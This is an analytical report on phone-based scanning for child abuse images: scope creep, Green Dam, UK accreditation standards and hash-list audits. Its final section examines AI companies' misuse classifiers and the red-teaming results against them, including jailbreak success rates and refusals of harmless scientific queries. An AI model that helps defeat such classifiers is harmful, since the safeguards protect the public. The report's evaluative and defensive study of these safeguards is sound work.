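A phone scanner built to find child abuse images could technically search for other material. The limits that have held so far are political: narrow statutes, a regulator that kept to them, and public opposition. Critics warn of scope creep, which means extending a monitoring system to targets, people or uses beyond its original purpose. Unlike evasion, scope creep happens while the scanner is working as its operator wants, because the operator, or a government behind it, decides to use it for something new.

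### The argument, step by step

Abelson and colleagues give the fullest version of the argument. Set out as premises and a conclusion, it looks like this:

1. The costly part of scanning phones is the general ability to do it, which means having software on everyone's device that can read private content and act on what it finds.
2. Once that software is in place, changing the target takes only a new hash list or a new model, delivered in an ordinary update.
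3. Outsiders cannot see the change, because a list of abuse images has to stay secret.
4. Governments will want to search for other things, and many can legally compel companies to help.
5. Therefore only policy keeps the scanner to its purpose.

They thought courts might order phones to block intimate images shared without consent, and that copyright owners might then sue to make phones block pirated material. They also expected pressure to add face recognition, because NCMEC also looks for missing children. They expected governments in places with weaker legal protections to search for LGBTQ+ content, political activists and rivals.

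The conclusion could mean that no technical barrier prevents expansion, so the limit depends on law and politics. It could also mean, more strongly, that the limit will eventually fail. Abelson and colleagues lean towards the stronger claim when they write that after the next terrorist scare "a little push" will be enough to remove the protections. The premises support the weaker claim well, but the stronger one also needs evidence that governments able to extend a scanner usually do so.

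A scanner gives phone makers less new power than it seems to, because they can already install any software they like through an update, but it does make a government's demands harder to refuse. Once the scanner exists, the company can no longer object that it would have to build one, since complying only requires editing a list. Abelson and colleagues add that in 2021 the EU, Australia and Britain already had laws that let them order companies to retarget existing scanning tools.

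### Four kinds of expansion

The second premise is true of some expansions and not of others.

| Expansion | Example | What the operator has to change |
|---|---|---|
| New content | Terrorist images as well as abuse images | The hash list for known images, or the model for new images and text |
| New people | Adults as well as children | Possibly only a setting, if the software is already on every phone |
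| New consequences | A report to the police instead of a blurred picture | The software, plus a channel for reports and people to read them |
| New places | Pictures that never leave the phone, or laptops as well as phones | The scanner's access to files, or a new version for the new device |

Adding known pictures to a hash list is as easy as the argument suggests, but extending a scanner from pictures to conversations is much harder and produces many more errors. Abelson and colleagues report that Europol searches text with a list of about 5,000 words, including slang for drugs and guns. A phone scanner using such a list would presumably report anyone who used enough of the words, including many hunters, gun collectors and novelists. An expansion can therefore be technically easy and still fail because it produces more alarms than anyone can handle.

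### How strong are the proposed limits?

Apple's rule that every hash must come from organisations under two governments limits only what new content can be scanned for. It would not stop scanning from being extended to new people, consequences or places, and it depends on the integrity of the hash list. Hooda, Labunets and colleagues (2022), in *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance*, found in experiments that someone who tampered with a hash list could use phone scanners to watch physical locations.

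A law can define a scanner's target narrowly. In March 2026, Lord Nash, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, proposed an amendment that would have required phones and tablets to block CSAM. According to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), the amendment defined CSAM by reference to two existing criminal statutes, so a minister could not have added political material by regulation. But if Parliament had later widened the offences in those statutes, the scanner's target would presumably have widened too, without a separate debate about scanning.

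Courts can stop an expansion that a legislature has approved, and opponents can make good use of the European rulings on encryption and bulk analysis. But somebody has to bring a case, and people cannot challenge a change to a secret list if they don't know about it. Courts can also order an expansion themselves, which is how Abelson and colleagues expected the first one to happen.

Companies can promise to refuse, as Apple did in 2021. Apple has since shown that it will withdraw a security feature to keep a promise of this kind. The British government had reportedly wanted access to encrypted iCloud data, according to *Children Are Not the Enemy* (Ramokapane, Huan and colleagues, 2026). In early 2025 Apple stopped offering its optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud to new British customers instead of building a back door, according to *Großbritannien* (Bergmann, 2026). A scanner would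 make refusal harder, because a company that receives a list of hashes cannot tell what the pictures behind them show, and so may not recognise a demand it would otherwise refuse.

A system's design can sometimes provide a firmer limit. Abelson and colleagues cite copier software that stops people from copying banknotes and speed cameras that detect only speeding vehicles at one location. They also cite mobile phone wiretapping systems, which support only a limited number of taps, are supposed to require a judge's order, and leave records that auditors can check. They want comparable limits on what a scanner can look for, which parts of the device it can reach, and who sets the targets and receives the alerts.

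A hash matcher is hard to limit to certain targets, because it compares hashes the same way whether the original picture showed abuse or a protest. Limits on reach and reporting are easier to build, because engineers can deny a scanner access to most files or give it no way to send anything out. A later update could remove those limits too, but it would have to change the software and not just the list of hashes, so researchers who inspect the software would have a better chance of noticing.

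### Green Dam

China's Green Dam is the most cited example of a scanner that went beyond its stated purpose. The government required it on new PCs and presented it as a pornography filter. Abelson and colleagues call it the first client-side scanning system deployed at scale.

Wolchok, Yao and Halderman (2009), in *Analysis of the Green Dam Censorware System*, found that the Chinese filter Green Dam blocked politically sensitive material as well as adult content, and that it had serious security holes. In tests described in OpenNet Initiative's *China's Green Dam*, the program's default settings blocked gaming, gay content, religious sites and political themes. The program also monitored other software, and could suddenly shut down a word processor or an email program if it detected forbidden speech. The testers called it far more intrusive than any other content filter they had reviewed.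 According to Abelson and colleagues, it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", the name of a spiritual movement that China bans, and reported them to the authorities.

Green Dam is good evidence that a government can use child protection or decency as a cover for political filtering. It is weaker evidence that a scanner's purpose expands over time, because the political terms were already there when researchers first examined the program. The government had misdescribed what the scanner was for. Safeguards against later changes, such as a published fingerprint of the list, would only have confirmed that every PC had the same list, including the political terms.

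The case also counts against the third premise, that outsiders cannot see what a scanner targets. Because the Michigan researchers had the program, they could examine what it blocked, and they published their analysis in June 2009, before the requirement took effect. Publicity had some effect even in China, where bugs and widespread protests delayed the program's nationwide introduction, according to Radio Free Asia's *Green Dam Flooded with Problems*.

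Apple's encrypted list would have prevented such an analysis. The third premise therefore applies best to carefully designed CSAM scanners, because the secrecy that protects victims also prevents the public from checking what they scan for.

### New content

European governments were discussing broad uses for scanning before they had a scanner. Abelson and colleagues describe an EU push for client-side scanning from July 2020 that concerned terrorism as well as child abuse. The Commission's 2022 proposal covered only child sexual abuse, but it was broader than Apple's plan because it included new images and grooming. These targets were in the first draft, so they were not added to a scanner already in use. The draft does show that lawmakers did not see known images as a natural limit, though they had a serious reason to go further, which was to find ongoing abuse.

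Since 2025 the EU has mostly moved in the other direction. The Council dropped compulsory detection orders, and the temporary regulation now in force excludes end-to-end encrypted messages. EFF welcomed the Council's change but noted that scanning could still expand, because the Council's text lists voluntary detection among the measures a company can take to reduce risk. If a regulator judges whether the company has done enough, the company may find that scanning is the safest way to satisfy it, and the scanning is then no longer really voluntary. The leaked Irish proposal on encrypted messages suggests that the EU's retreat may not be permanent.

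Britain provides the clearest case of scanning being extended to new content. Ofcom (2026) warned platforms on 9 September that by the end of that month they should have hash matching in place for illegal intimate images, including explicit deepfakes, or prove that their other systems curb the spread of such images. It had announced the measure in May. Under Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services*, a match leads to a judgement on whether the picture is illegal. Ofcom regards adult sites and instant messaging services as particularly high-risk.

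This is the first expansion that Abelson and colleagues predicted, and it took about five years. They imagined a court ordering phones to block the pictures. Instead, a regulator recommended hash matching to online services in a published code, so anyone can see the new target and object to it.

LBC reports that the House of Lords voted by 192 to 155 for a legal register of the digital fingerprints, or hashes, of intimate images shared without consent, to replace reliance on voluntary registers. In a debate on 2 March 2026, recorded by Parallel Parliament, a speaker argued that the victims of this abuse deserve "the exact same proactive statutory infrastructure" as exists for CSAM. It is hard to reply that hash matching was only meant for children, because the harm is real, the technology is the same, and the victims can fairly ask why the law helps others and not them. Scope creep can happen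 through a series of reasonable requests, each easier to grant because of the one before, even when the government has no bad intentions.

Some expansions still fail. Ofcom, for example, dropped its plan for automatic fraud detection. Its most intrusive power, the Technology Notice, has also stayed narrow, covering only terrorism and child sexual exploitation and abuse (Ofcom, 2026). In 2021, Abelson and colleagues had worried about a draft British law that would have required blocking some legal speech online. FIPR (2026), a British group that studies information policy, urged Ofcom in February not to extend the mandate of "accredited technologies" and to regulate for the desired outcomes instead. The predictions about copyright and face recognition have not come true in the EU or British measures on private messages and phones.

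### New people

Britain's plan to block nude pictures on phones was aimed at children, and an age check would exempt adults, according to the UK government's *New plans to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images*. In practice, the software would have to be on any phone a child might use, so most of the population would carry it and the age limit would be one of its settings.

In November 2026 a cross-party group of peers and MPs demanded image blocking for users of all ages. Its leaders are Lord Nash and Jess Phillips, a Labour MP who resigned as safeguarding minister in May, accusing the government of hesitating over on-device protection. Under the proposal, as Bergmann describes it, phones and tablets would check every picture and video and obscure suspected CSAM before it appeared on the screen. The software would cover AI-generated material and livestreams, and a compulsory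 update would add it to existing devices. If the government does not adopt the idea, Nash plans to propose it as an amendment to a national security bill.

The campaign gained ground quickly. Lynch (2026), in *UK Government considering blocking child sexual abuse images on all smartphones*, reported on 1 December that the Labour politician Lisa Nandy had said the government was considering such a requirement. About 50 Labour MPs reportedly support blocking. Opponents have also organised, and the civil-liberties group Big Brother Watch, in its statement *BBC* (2026), calls the software "experimental AI spyware" and rejects it as a serious way to tackle the problem.

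Nash proposed blocking on all phones in March, before ministers gave Apple and Google their ultimatum about children, so the idea of covering everyone did not start with the children's plan. He withdrew his amendment after the government promised to do more work on the technology. The children's plan also concerns all nudity, while the campaign concerns only CSAM, so the government could not cover adults just by changing the age setting. But a government that has already required one scanner in every phone's operating system will find it harder to argue that a second is impossible or improper.

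Covering everyone would also produce more mistakes. Nash, who declared that he invests in software companies, told the Lords that the remaining problem was reaching 99% accuracy with fewer than 1% false positives, and that everyone he had consulted was confident it could be done. At a false positive rate of 1%, a phone that checked 200 harmless pictures a day would wrongly block two of them. Bergmann notes that the campaign has not specified how accurate the software must be or what should happen after a false alarm.

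### New consequences

A scanner that wrongly blocked two pictures a day on each phone would irritate users. If it reported those pictures, police in a country with tens of millions of phones would receive tens of millions of innocent pictures a day. Changing this scanner from blocking to reporting would therefore do more damage than expanding it in any other way.

The record is fairly reassuring. Nash's March amendment required regulations to ensure that the software "does not, and cannot be used to" collect data, send it off the device, or identify the user. This is much stronger than a promise not to report, because a phone with reporting merely switched off would not satisfy it.

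Apple's Communication Safety is the best available test of what happens to a scanner over several years, because it has actually run on phones. Since 2021 Apple has extended it from pictures in Messages to video and other apps, and with iOS 27 it is on automatically for every account under 18, according to Bergmann. Its results still stay within the family unless a child chooses to report a picture to Apple. This shows that a scanner can spread widely without becoming a system for reporting its users. However, one company's feature cannot show what governments would do, particularly since Apple sells its phones partly on privacy.

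Green Dam is the exception, if it reported forbidden terms to the authorities. As far as outsiders can tell, that function was in the program from the start.

### New places

Apple's abandoned CSAM scanner would have checked only pictures being uploaded to iCloud. Abelson and colleagues warned that a minimal change could make such a scanner search everything on the phone, including pictures the owner never meant to share. Nash's amendment would have openly required something close to this, since it covered recording and viewing CSAM as well as sending it. The software would have had to check what the camera captured and what the screen displayed.

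The amendment also required regulations that would let a minister extend it beyond smartphones and tablets to other kinds of device. Both Houses of Parliament had to approve the main regulations, but the text did not clearly require their approval for adding devices.

Where a scanner sits affects how much more it could be used to monitor. A scanner inside a messaging app can normally reach only that app's content, because phones keep apps separate. A scanner in the operating system can monitor every app. Abelson and colleagues compare the potential reach of such a scanner to that of the software police install on a suspect's phone with a warrant, which can record passwords and switch on the microphone. Nash's amendment called for "system software", so its ban on sending data would have had to restrain a program with very broad access.

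Ofcom said in November that the Online Safety Act gives it no power to regulate devices. This is the best evidence that a legal limit can survive pressure from campaigners. But the limit applied only to Ofcom, and the government was already preparing a separate law for phones. Ofcom's answer therefore sent the question to Parliament, where supporters have to win a public vote.

### Which version of the argument the record supports

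An update could remove any technical limit proposed so far. Where boundaries held, it was because a legislature, a regulator or the public defended them. But the stronger claim that expansion is inevitable does not fit the EU's retreat from compulsory scanning, the British power that still covers only terrorism and child abuse, or the predictions of expansion that have not come true.

The evidence suggests that once people accept scanning for one purpose, others will ask for the same protection, often with good reason, and some will get it. Britain went from matching CSAM to matching intimate images, and campaigners for a scanner on every phone have persuaded the government to consider it. These steps happened in public, through codes, amendments and newspaper campaigns, which gave opponents a chance to respond.

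Secret expansion of a scanner's targets remains largely untested, because no democratic government has yet required phones to carry an encrypted hash list that reports its matches. The absence of a scandal about such lists therefore proves very little. Critics have a stronger case when they cite the public demands of the past year than when they predict a hidden change to a list. Their case is strongest against scanners in the operating system, which already have access to everything on the device and which a later law could require to find and report new targets.

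## What does official accreditation of a scanner show?

Accreditation under Britain's new scheme mainly shows that a developer has tested its scanner thoroughly and kept good records. It does not show that the scanner's error rate is below a fixed limit or that the scanner would be safe inside a particular app. Accreditation still matters because Ofcom can order a service to use a scanner only if Ofcom or someone it appoints has accredited that scanner. Ofcom knows of no other regulator that has tried to accredit tools for detecting terrorism or child abuse content, so there is little to compare the scheme with.

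The government published the standards on 4 September 2026 as *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026). CSEA stands for child sexual exploitation and abuse. The marking scheme comes from a draft in Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026), published in May. Ministers could change the draft before approving it, so its pass marks are Ofcom's advice and may not be the final rule.

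### What a developer has to prove

The draft takes a broad view of accuracy. It has four principles, divided into 16 objectives:

| Principle | What the developer needs evidence of |
|---|---|
| Technical performance | Error rates, good test data, repeatable results and agreement with human experts |
| Fairness | Checks for bias, careful handling of data and decisions that people can understand |
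| Robustness | Secure development, reliable operation, recovery from failures and resistance to attacks |
| Maintainability | Management of updates, quality checks, data retention and customer feedback |

Developers answer several questions on each objective and send documents to support their answers. An answer earns 5 points if the evidence is robust and comprehensive, 1 point if it has notable limitations, and nothing if it is missing or appears misleading. There is no grade between 1 and 5, so a developer whose evidence had notable limitations on every question would score 20 out of 100 on every objective and fail.

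To pass, a tool must score at least 80 out of 100 on the objective for performance metrics and at least 40 on every other objective. It must also score at least 60 on each principle and overall.

The overall pass mark has no effect, because a tool that scores at least 60 on all four principles must also average at least 60. The overall score is a weighted average, in which maintainability counts for 10% and each of the other principles for 30%. A higher overall pass mark would have had an effect, and CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care and protection, suggested in the consultation that it might give people more confidence in accredited tools.

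### Working out a score

An objective's score is the number of points earned, divided by the maximum and multiplied by 100. Ofcom has published sample questions, including five on performance metrics. These ask about:

- overall error rates
- difficult cases
- performance over long periods
- the effect of differences in the input, such as image resolution
- the handling of uncertain results

To pass, a developer has to answer at least four of the five questions in full. Four full answers and one blank earn 20 of the 25 available points, or exactly 80%, so the tool passes. Three full answers and two partial ones earn 17 points, or 68%, and it fails. Under the sample marking guide, full marks on either of the first two questions also call for some independent evaluation. At least one of those two must get full marks, so a developer could not pass on internal tests alone, though it could presumably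 choose who did the independent evaluation.

The requirements on deliberate attacks are much weaker. The three sample questions for the objective on threats cover how the developer reduces the risk of people circumventing the tool, how it adapts the tool to new kinds of altered content, and how the tool handles advanced attacks. The last calls for evidence from simulations. One full answer, one partial answer and one blank earn 6 of 15 points, or 40%, which is a pass even if the blank is the question about advanced attacks.

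Robustness as a whole must still reach 60, but a developer can make up the points elsewhere:

| Robustness objective | Questions | Points earned | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure development | 7 | 35 of 35 | 100 |
| Consistent performance over time | 3 | 6 of 15 | 40 |
| Handling and recovery from failures | 4 | 8 of 20 | 40 |
| Reliable operation across services and devices | 3 | 6 of 15 | 40 |
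| Detecting and resisting threats | 3 | 6 of 15 | 40 |
| Robustness as a whole | 20 | 61 of 100 | 61 |

This developer passes with full marks for secure development and the minimum for everything else. A principle's score is the total of the points for all its questions, so an objective with seven questions counts for more than twice as much as one with three. The seven questions cover topics such as secure coding, staff responsibilities and the protection of sensitive data. These matter to anyone with the software on their phone, but the questions don't measure how easily an altered abuse image would get past it.

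Ofcom describes the questions as illustrative and may change them, which would change these results. The simplest fix would be to set a pass mark of 80 for resistance to attacks as well.

Ofcom can also exclude some objectives from the calculation. Some developers build tools without access to the underlying data. If such a developer satisfies Ofcom that it cannot provide evidence about bias, data processing or agreement with human experts, Ofcom leaves the related questions out of the score. This is fair to the developer, but it can remove the check on whether the tool's judgements match those of human experts.

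### No maximum false positive rate

Developers must report their tool's false positive rate, but the draft sets no maximum. Ofcom strengthened this part after its consultation by requiring evidence of the false positive rate and giving performance metrics a higher pass mark than other objectives.

On the invented messaging service with 10 billion items a day, one scanner might raise 10 million false alarms a day and another only 1,000. Both could get the same marks if their developers test and document them equally well. The draft requires results showing that the tool can detect the targeted content and is suitable for its intended environment, but gives assessors no number to compare those results with.

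The draft does not set a minimum size for the test either, although the sample questions reserve full marks for large-scale testing. A small test can miss rare errors. If a scanner makes no mistakes on a random sample of harmless images, the highest plausible error rate, at 95% confidence, is about three divided by the number of images. A developer that tested 100,000 harmless images without a mistake could truthfully report a false positive rate of zero, but the true rate could still be three in 100,000, which would mean 300,000 false alarms a day on the invented service. Showing that the rate is below one in 10 million would take about 30 million harmless images.

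Ofcom argues that when it accredits a tool, it does not know which service might have to use it. This is a reasonable argument against a single limit, because the rate a service can tolerate depends on how common abuse is there. Ofcom expects to consider the rate when it decides whether to send a notice to a particular company.

But Ofcom could set different limits for different uses, and a limit for private messaging could rule out tools that would overwhelm any large messenger. When Ukie, the video games trade body, asked for requirements that reflect the risks of different kinds of service, Ofcom replied that it was not clear how it could do this. It could base the requirements on a tool's intended use, since its sample application form already includes a question about whether the tool is meant for messaging, search or livestreaming.

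### Auditing the evidence or testing the tool

In an audit, assessors score documents that the developer supplies, while in an independent test they run the tool on images they have chosen and count its mistakes. One respondent pointed Ofcom to the example of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which evaluates companies' face-recognition software.

Ofcom's *Technology Notices consultation* proposed an audit in every case and asked whether tools that passed should also undergo independent testing. CELCIS supported the additional testing because it would corroborate the developer's evidence. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, wanted a robust standard and an independent evaluation of what applicants submit. It was concerned that a false alarm could link someone to terrorism or child abuse. The audit meets part of the ICO's request because Ofcom or its appointee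 evaluates the applicant's evidence, but the assessors don't produce their own.

MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that Ofcom rejected mandatory testing for now on legal, technical and cost grounds. Ofcom also worried that testing would deter developers, who apply for accreditation voluntarily. If no developer applies or passes, Ofcom has no tool it can order a company to use.

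That worry is a weak reason to lower the standard. Ofcom accepts in its impact assessment that if no tool could meet its standards, this would probably mean that "no applicants had sufficiently accurate technology". Ofcom would then be unable to order the use of a tool, which would be in line with the Act. The same reasoning would apply if every tool failed an independent test.

The cost argument has more substance. Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025), carried out by the consultancy PUBLIC, gives these estimates:

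| Scheme | First year | Each later year of accreditation |
|---|---|---|
| Audit alone | £233,000 to £1.8 million | £146,000 to £628,000 |
| Audit and independent testing | £1.2 million to £9.3 million | £340,000 to £1.1 million |

Testing makes the first year about five times as expensive, mostly because it needs secure computers and suitable test images. The study forecasts 40 to 80 applicants per accreditation period. Even if testing added £7.5 million and only 40 developers applied, the extra first-year cost would be under £190,000 per applicant. That is a lot for a small developer, but a modest public expense for checking software that the state could require in an app with millions of users.

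The legal obstacle is harder to remove. A tester needs abuse material to measure how much of it a scanner catches. The feasibility study notes that the law now allows access in defined cases, but few organisations are eligible to handle the material. Ofcom would need formal agreements with those organisations, strict access controls and probably its own secure premises, because people the consultants interviewed preferred to keep such images out of the cloud. Ofcom would also have to decide whether to hire an outside tester, give developers remote access to the test or run their tools itself in a closed environment.

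This obstacle affects only part of the test. Measuring false alarms requires harmless images, which are lawful to hold, and Ofcom expected an ideal test set to consist mainly of them. It could therefore start by independently testing how often a tool flags harmless material and leave detection rates to the audit. To test a hash matcher, it would need a list of fingerprints but not the images used to make them. Some harmless pictures would be difficult to collect, particularly medical and family photographs of children like the ones that led to Mark losing his Google account. A partial test would still provide a false positive rate that did not come from the developer.

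Several respondents proposed a compromise in which developers would run the tests themselves but use common data. The National Crime Agency (NCA), which leads British investigations into serious crime, recommended a stated ratio of illegal to harmless images and thought that testing every tool on the same images could build trust. Videntifier, a supplier of hash-matching software, suggested that developers report results against named industry databases or a standard test set.

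Ofcom replied that it would have no straightforward way to know whether developers had run such tests honestly or had added processing to make their tools look more accurate. That is a good objection, but it applies even more strongly to the audit, in which developers both run the tests and choose the data.

### When the software changes

Developers update approved scanners to fix faults and respond to new forms of evasion, so the version on people's phones may soon differ from the one the assessors examined.

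The feasibility study describes a possible rule that would tie accreditation to a particular version of a scanner. Ofcom could not require a significantly updated version until that version had been accredited, but the old one would stay accredited until the end of its proposed four-year period.

If offenders found a way around an accredited scanner and the repair counted as a significant update, a company under a notice might have to keep using the weaker version while the new one went through accreditation, which the study expects to take four to nine months. If the repair did not count as significant, the company would install software that no assessor had examined.

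In the consultation, the NCA worried that a company might update its own systems faster than the accredited tool could be upgraded. Cyacomb, which makes tools for finding abuse images, asked which changes would take a tool outside its accreditation. Ofcom answered that its questions cover how developers test updates, but it has put off deciding the rule on re-accreditation until it sets up the scheme.

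Cyacomb also suggested that Ofcom might accredit hash matching in general instead of individual products. Ofcom reasonably refused, because two hash matchers can make very different numbers of mistakes depending on how they compute fingerprints and how closely the fingerprints must match.

Accreditation covers the software but not the hash list, even though the list determines what a hash matcher looks for. A curator could therefore add thousands of entries, some of them wrong, without affecting the scanner's accreditation. Videntifier wanted Ofcom to accredit good databases as well. Another respondent warned of errors in shared databases, including the one that technology companies use for terrorist content. Ofcom replied that it would consider such errors before issuing a notice, and that it could specify which database a company had to use.

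### What accreditation leaves for later

Many respondents wanted Ofcom to consider the risks of scanning before accrediting any tool. A campaign by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group asked Ofcom to score the dangers a tool could create, including the weakening of end-to-end encryption. One respondent wanted Ofcom to automatically reject any tool that undermined encryption. The social network X said that accreditation was inappropriate for encrypted services because nobody could identify particular content on them without compromising the encryption.

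Ofcom replied that accreditation measures accuracy in the abstract, not in a particular setting such as an encrypted app. Ofcom has not excluded any type of technology because the Act does not. It acknowledges that suitable technology may not currently exist, but says it does not need to decide this yet.

Ofcom gave a similar answer to groups that wanted a human rights assessment. The Internet Society, which promotes an open internet, cited a framework from the British research centre REPHRAIN for evaluating tools that look for abuse images in encrypted services. Ofcom says its own objectives closely match that framework, except that REPHRAIN's framework includes a formal human rights assessment for a specific planned use. Ofcom will consider human rights when it knows which company might receive a notice.

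Ofcom would have to judge proportionality before ordering a company to use a scanner, which makes sense because the answer depends on the service and its users. An accredited scanner might therefore be unsuitable for every encrypted messenger in Britain. Yet Ofcom has promised only to consider whether an independent test of the scanner on the company's service is appropriate. A scanner could in principle become compulsory even if only its developer, and evaluators chosen by the developer, had measured how often it is wrong.

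Ofcom says in the draft that accreditation does not mean it has approved a technology or endorsed its use. Two supporters of scanning, the IWF and the children's charity NSPCC, suggested a publicly recognised certificate, which the IWF compared to the Kitemark, a British safety label for products. Ofcom declined. But potential applicants told the feasibility study's researchers that their willingness to take part would depend on commercial benefits such as greater credibility and an advantage in winning contracts. Developers would therefore have good reason to present accreditation as an endorsement.

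The feasibility study estimates that Ofcom needs 6 to 14 months to design and establish the scheme. A first application then takes 4 to 9 months. If Ofcom began work only when the government published the standards, the first tool would be accredited between about July 2027 and August 2028.

### Auditing the hash list

An audit can check the hash list, which Ofcom's scheme does not cover. The American curator NCMEC had an outside company, Concentrix, examine the images and videos whose hashes are on its list, and published the result. Concentrix confirmed that 99.99% of the files it reviewed were child sexual abuse material under US federal law.

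This is much stronger evidence than a curator's assurance, because people outside the organisation looked at the actual files, which Apple's proposed auditors would not have done.

Even a very small share of wrong entries can matter on a long list. If 0.01% of NCMEC's 12.1 million hashes were wrong, that would be about 1,200 entries. Each could cause anywhere from no false alarms to thousands, depending on how popular the picture is.

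The audit also has several limits. It covers the list at one point in time, and NCMEC keeps adding to it. It uses the American definition, although the same list can trigger reports about people in countries with different laws. It does not show whether a company uses the list correctly, so it would not prevent false alarms from loose matching, which may be what happened at Amazon. Like any review of the files on a list, it cannot reveal that someone has removed an entry.

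### Proving where a list came from

Cryptography can let users verify some facts about a secret hash list without seeing it. Sarah Scheffler, Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer propose three such checks in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (2023).

The first lets outside organisations certify a list. For example, child-safety groups in several countries could each approve the same set of hashes. The provider would then give the phone a cryptographic proof that these groups approved the encrypted list it holds. The phone can verify this proof, which reveals none of the hashes. Under Apple's design, users would have had to trust the company and its auditors about where the list came from.

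The second check can prove that a particular lawful picture is not on the list. For example, a campaign group worried about censorship could ask about a well-known protest photograph. With the third check, users eventually find out if a false match has revealed their content to the provider.

These proofs make it harder for a provider to alter a list secretly, but they cannot show that the certified pictures are illegal. If all the organisations make the same mistake, or governments pressure them all, the proof will still be valid. Proving that one protest photograph is absent from the list does not show that others are absent. The methods also work only for hash lists. A classifier has no list of forbidden pictures, so a certificate could show who had approved the model but not everything it would flag.

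### Smart Sheriff

South Korea's experience is a warning against treating legal compliance as proof of safety. In 2015 the country began requiring mobile operators to provide software that blocks harmful content on phones used by people under 19. One app that met this requirement was Smart Sheriff, which an industry association had developed with government support. It let parents monitor and restrict their children's phone use.

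In September 2015, *Are the Kids Alright?*, a report by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, reviewed the app, which the state had promoted to protect children. Two security audits, by Citizen Lab and the German security company Cure53, had found 26 vulnerabilities. Attackers could have used them to obtain or tamper with the personal information of children and parents, or to disrupt the service. The app was later withdrawn.

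One developer made Smart Sheriff, and it did not scan for abuse images, so its faults do not show that every compulsory app would be insecure. Citizen Lab reviewed only the app's security and privacy, not how accurately it blocked harmful content or whether it made children safer. Findings about one version also may not apply to the next.

Ofcom's seven sample questions on secure development are meant to prevent such failures. But its assessors would score a developer's records of its security practices and checks, while Citizen Lab and Cure53 found the vulnerabilities by testing the app itself.

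## How well do AI companies' monitors of their users work?

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, tested new misuse classifiers on its traffic in December 2025. The classifiers flagged about one query in 2,000, and people paid to get past them rarely succeeded. These figures do not measure how many of the flagged queries were dangerous. Even when a flag is correct, the company has to decide what to do about the user. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user for breaking its rules but did not tell the police, and eight months later that user killed eight people in Canada.

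### From a prompt to a police referral

ChatGPT and Claude are hosted models, meaning they run on servers their companies control. A server needs the readable prompt to answer it, so the company can monitor users without putting anything on their devices or weakening encryption.

Anthropic says its classifiers are versions of Claude, specially trained or given instructions, that each look for one kind of violation during the conversation. Several can run at once. When one flags a possible violation, Anthropic can change how Claude responds or take action against the user.

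OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) sets out what happens to a user whose conversations look violent:

1. Automated systems, including classifiers, hash matching and blocklists, examine what users write and how they behave.
2. Trained staff look at each flagged account or conversation, along with the surrounding messages and the user's behaviour over time.
3. They dismiss the alarm, find a violation or pass the case on for closer review.
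4. If the violation is serious enough, OpenAI closes the account, may ban the user's other accounts and tries to stop new ones. The user can appeal.
5. A small number of cases that may involve serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation, which assesses the risk against set criteria.
6. If the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

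The second step gives OpenAI's reviewers the context that Google's lacked when they looked at Mark's photographs of his son.

The clearest legal duty in this process is the US requirement that providers report any CSAM they find. Anthropic also looks for it voluntarily, by comparing images uploaded to its own products with hashes of known CSAM. Companies must also hand over user data when the authorities make a valid legal demand. OpenAI (2025) says it may disclose data without one in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. OpenAI presents the classifiers, the bans and the police referrals about violence as its own policy. The courts must now decide whether a company has a legal duty to warn the police about a dangerous user.

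### Refusals, misses and costs

Anthropic has published detailed error figures for the classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in the sample of 5,000 Claude conversations. It also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

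Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested a much cheaper system. A very light check watches every exchange, and only the suspicious ones, about 5.5%, go on to a slower and more accurate classifier. Anthropic ran it for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of its models, and compared it with three earlier designs:

| System | Computing cost, relative to the previous generation | Serious holes found per million attempts | Queries refused |
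|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 19 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 150% | 9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers, the cheaper one first | 28% | 9 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5% | 5 | 0.050% |

A serious hole here means an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

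The fall in cost is the most convincing result. If the previous generation still added about 24% to the cost of running a model, the final system would add less than 1%, which would remove most of the financial reason to leave it off.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% of 2025, but the new design accounts for little of that fall. In their own comparison, the previous generation refused only 0.073% of queries, and two of the intermediate designs refused fewer than the final one.

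The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. Paid testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system over about 1,736 hours and found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours. If the system had been as vulnerable as the previous generation, they would have found 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none (treating the attempts as independent). Nobody in the programme found an attack that worked on all eight questions. But experts outside the programme had found general-purpose attacks on the earlier two-classifier design, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

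Cunningham and colleagues also replayed a set of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. The best version of the light check, working alone, let about 1.4% of attacks succeed at a setting that refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations in a public collection. Those attacks were not designed to beat this check, and ones that were would probably succeed more often.

The mistakes of the light check and the slower classifier were also less similar than those of two classifiers of the same kind. Apple never published this sort of evidence about its second perceptual hash.

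The light check flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, though Cunningham and colleagues do not say by how much. Most people never ask Claude about toxins or viruses, so scientists who ask about them at work could be refused far more often than the average of one request in 2,000.

### What one refusal in 2,000 could mean

The 0.05% figure includes both correct and mistaken refusals. Separating them requires assumptions, and the ones here are not Anthropic's. Suppose a company handles 100 million queries a day, one in a million is a request for help with a weapon, and the classifier catches 90% of those. The classifier would then refuse 50,000 queries a day, and 90 of them, or about one in 560, would be dangerous.

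The assumption about how rare dangerous queries are matters most:

| Dangerous queries (assumed) | Refusals a day | Correct refusals a day | Share of refusals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 50,000 | 9,000 | 18% |
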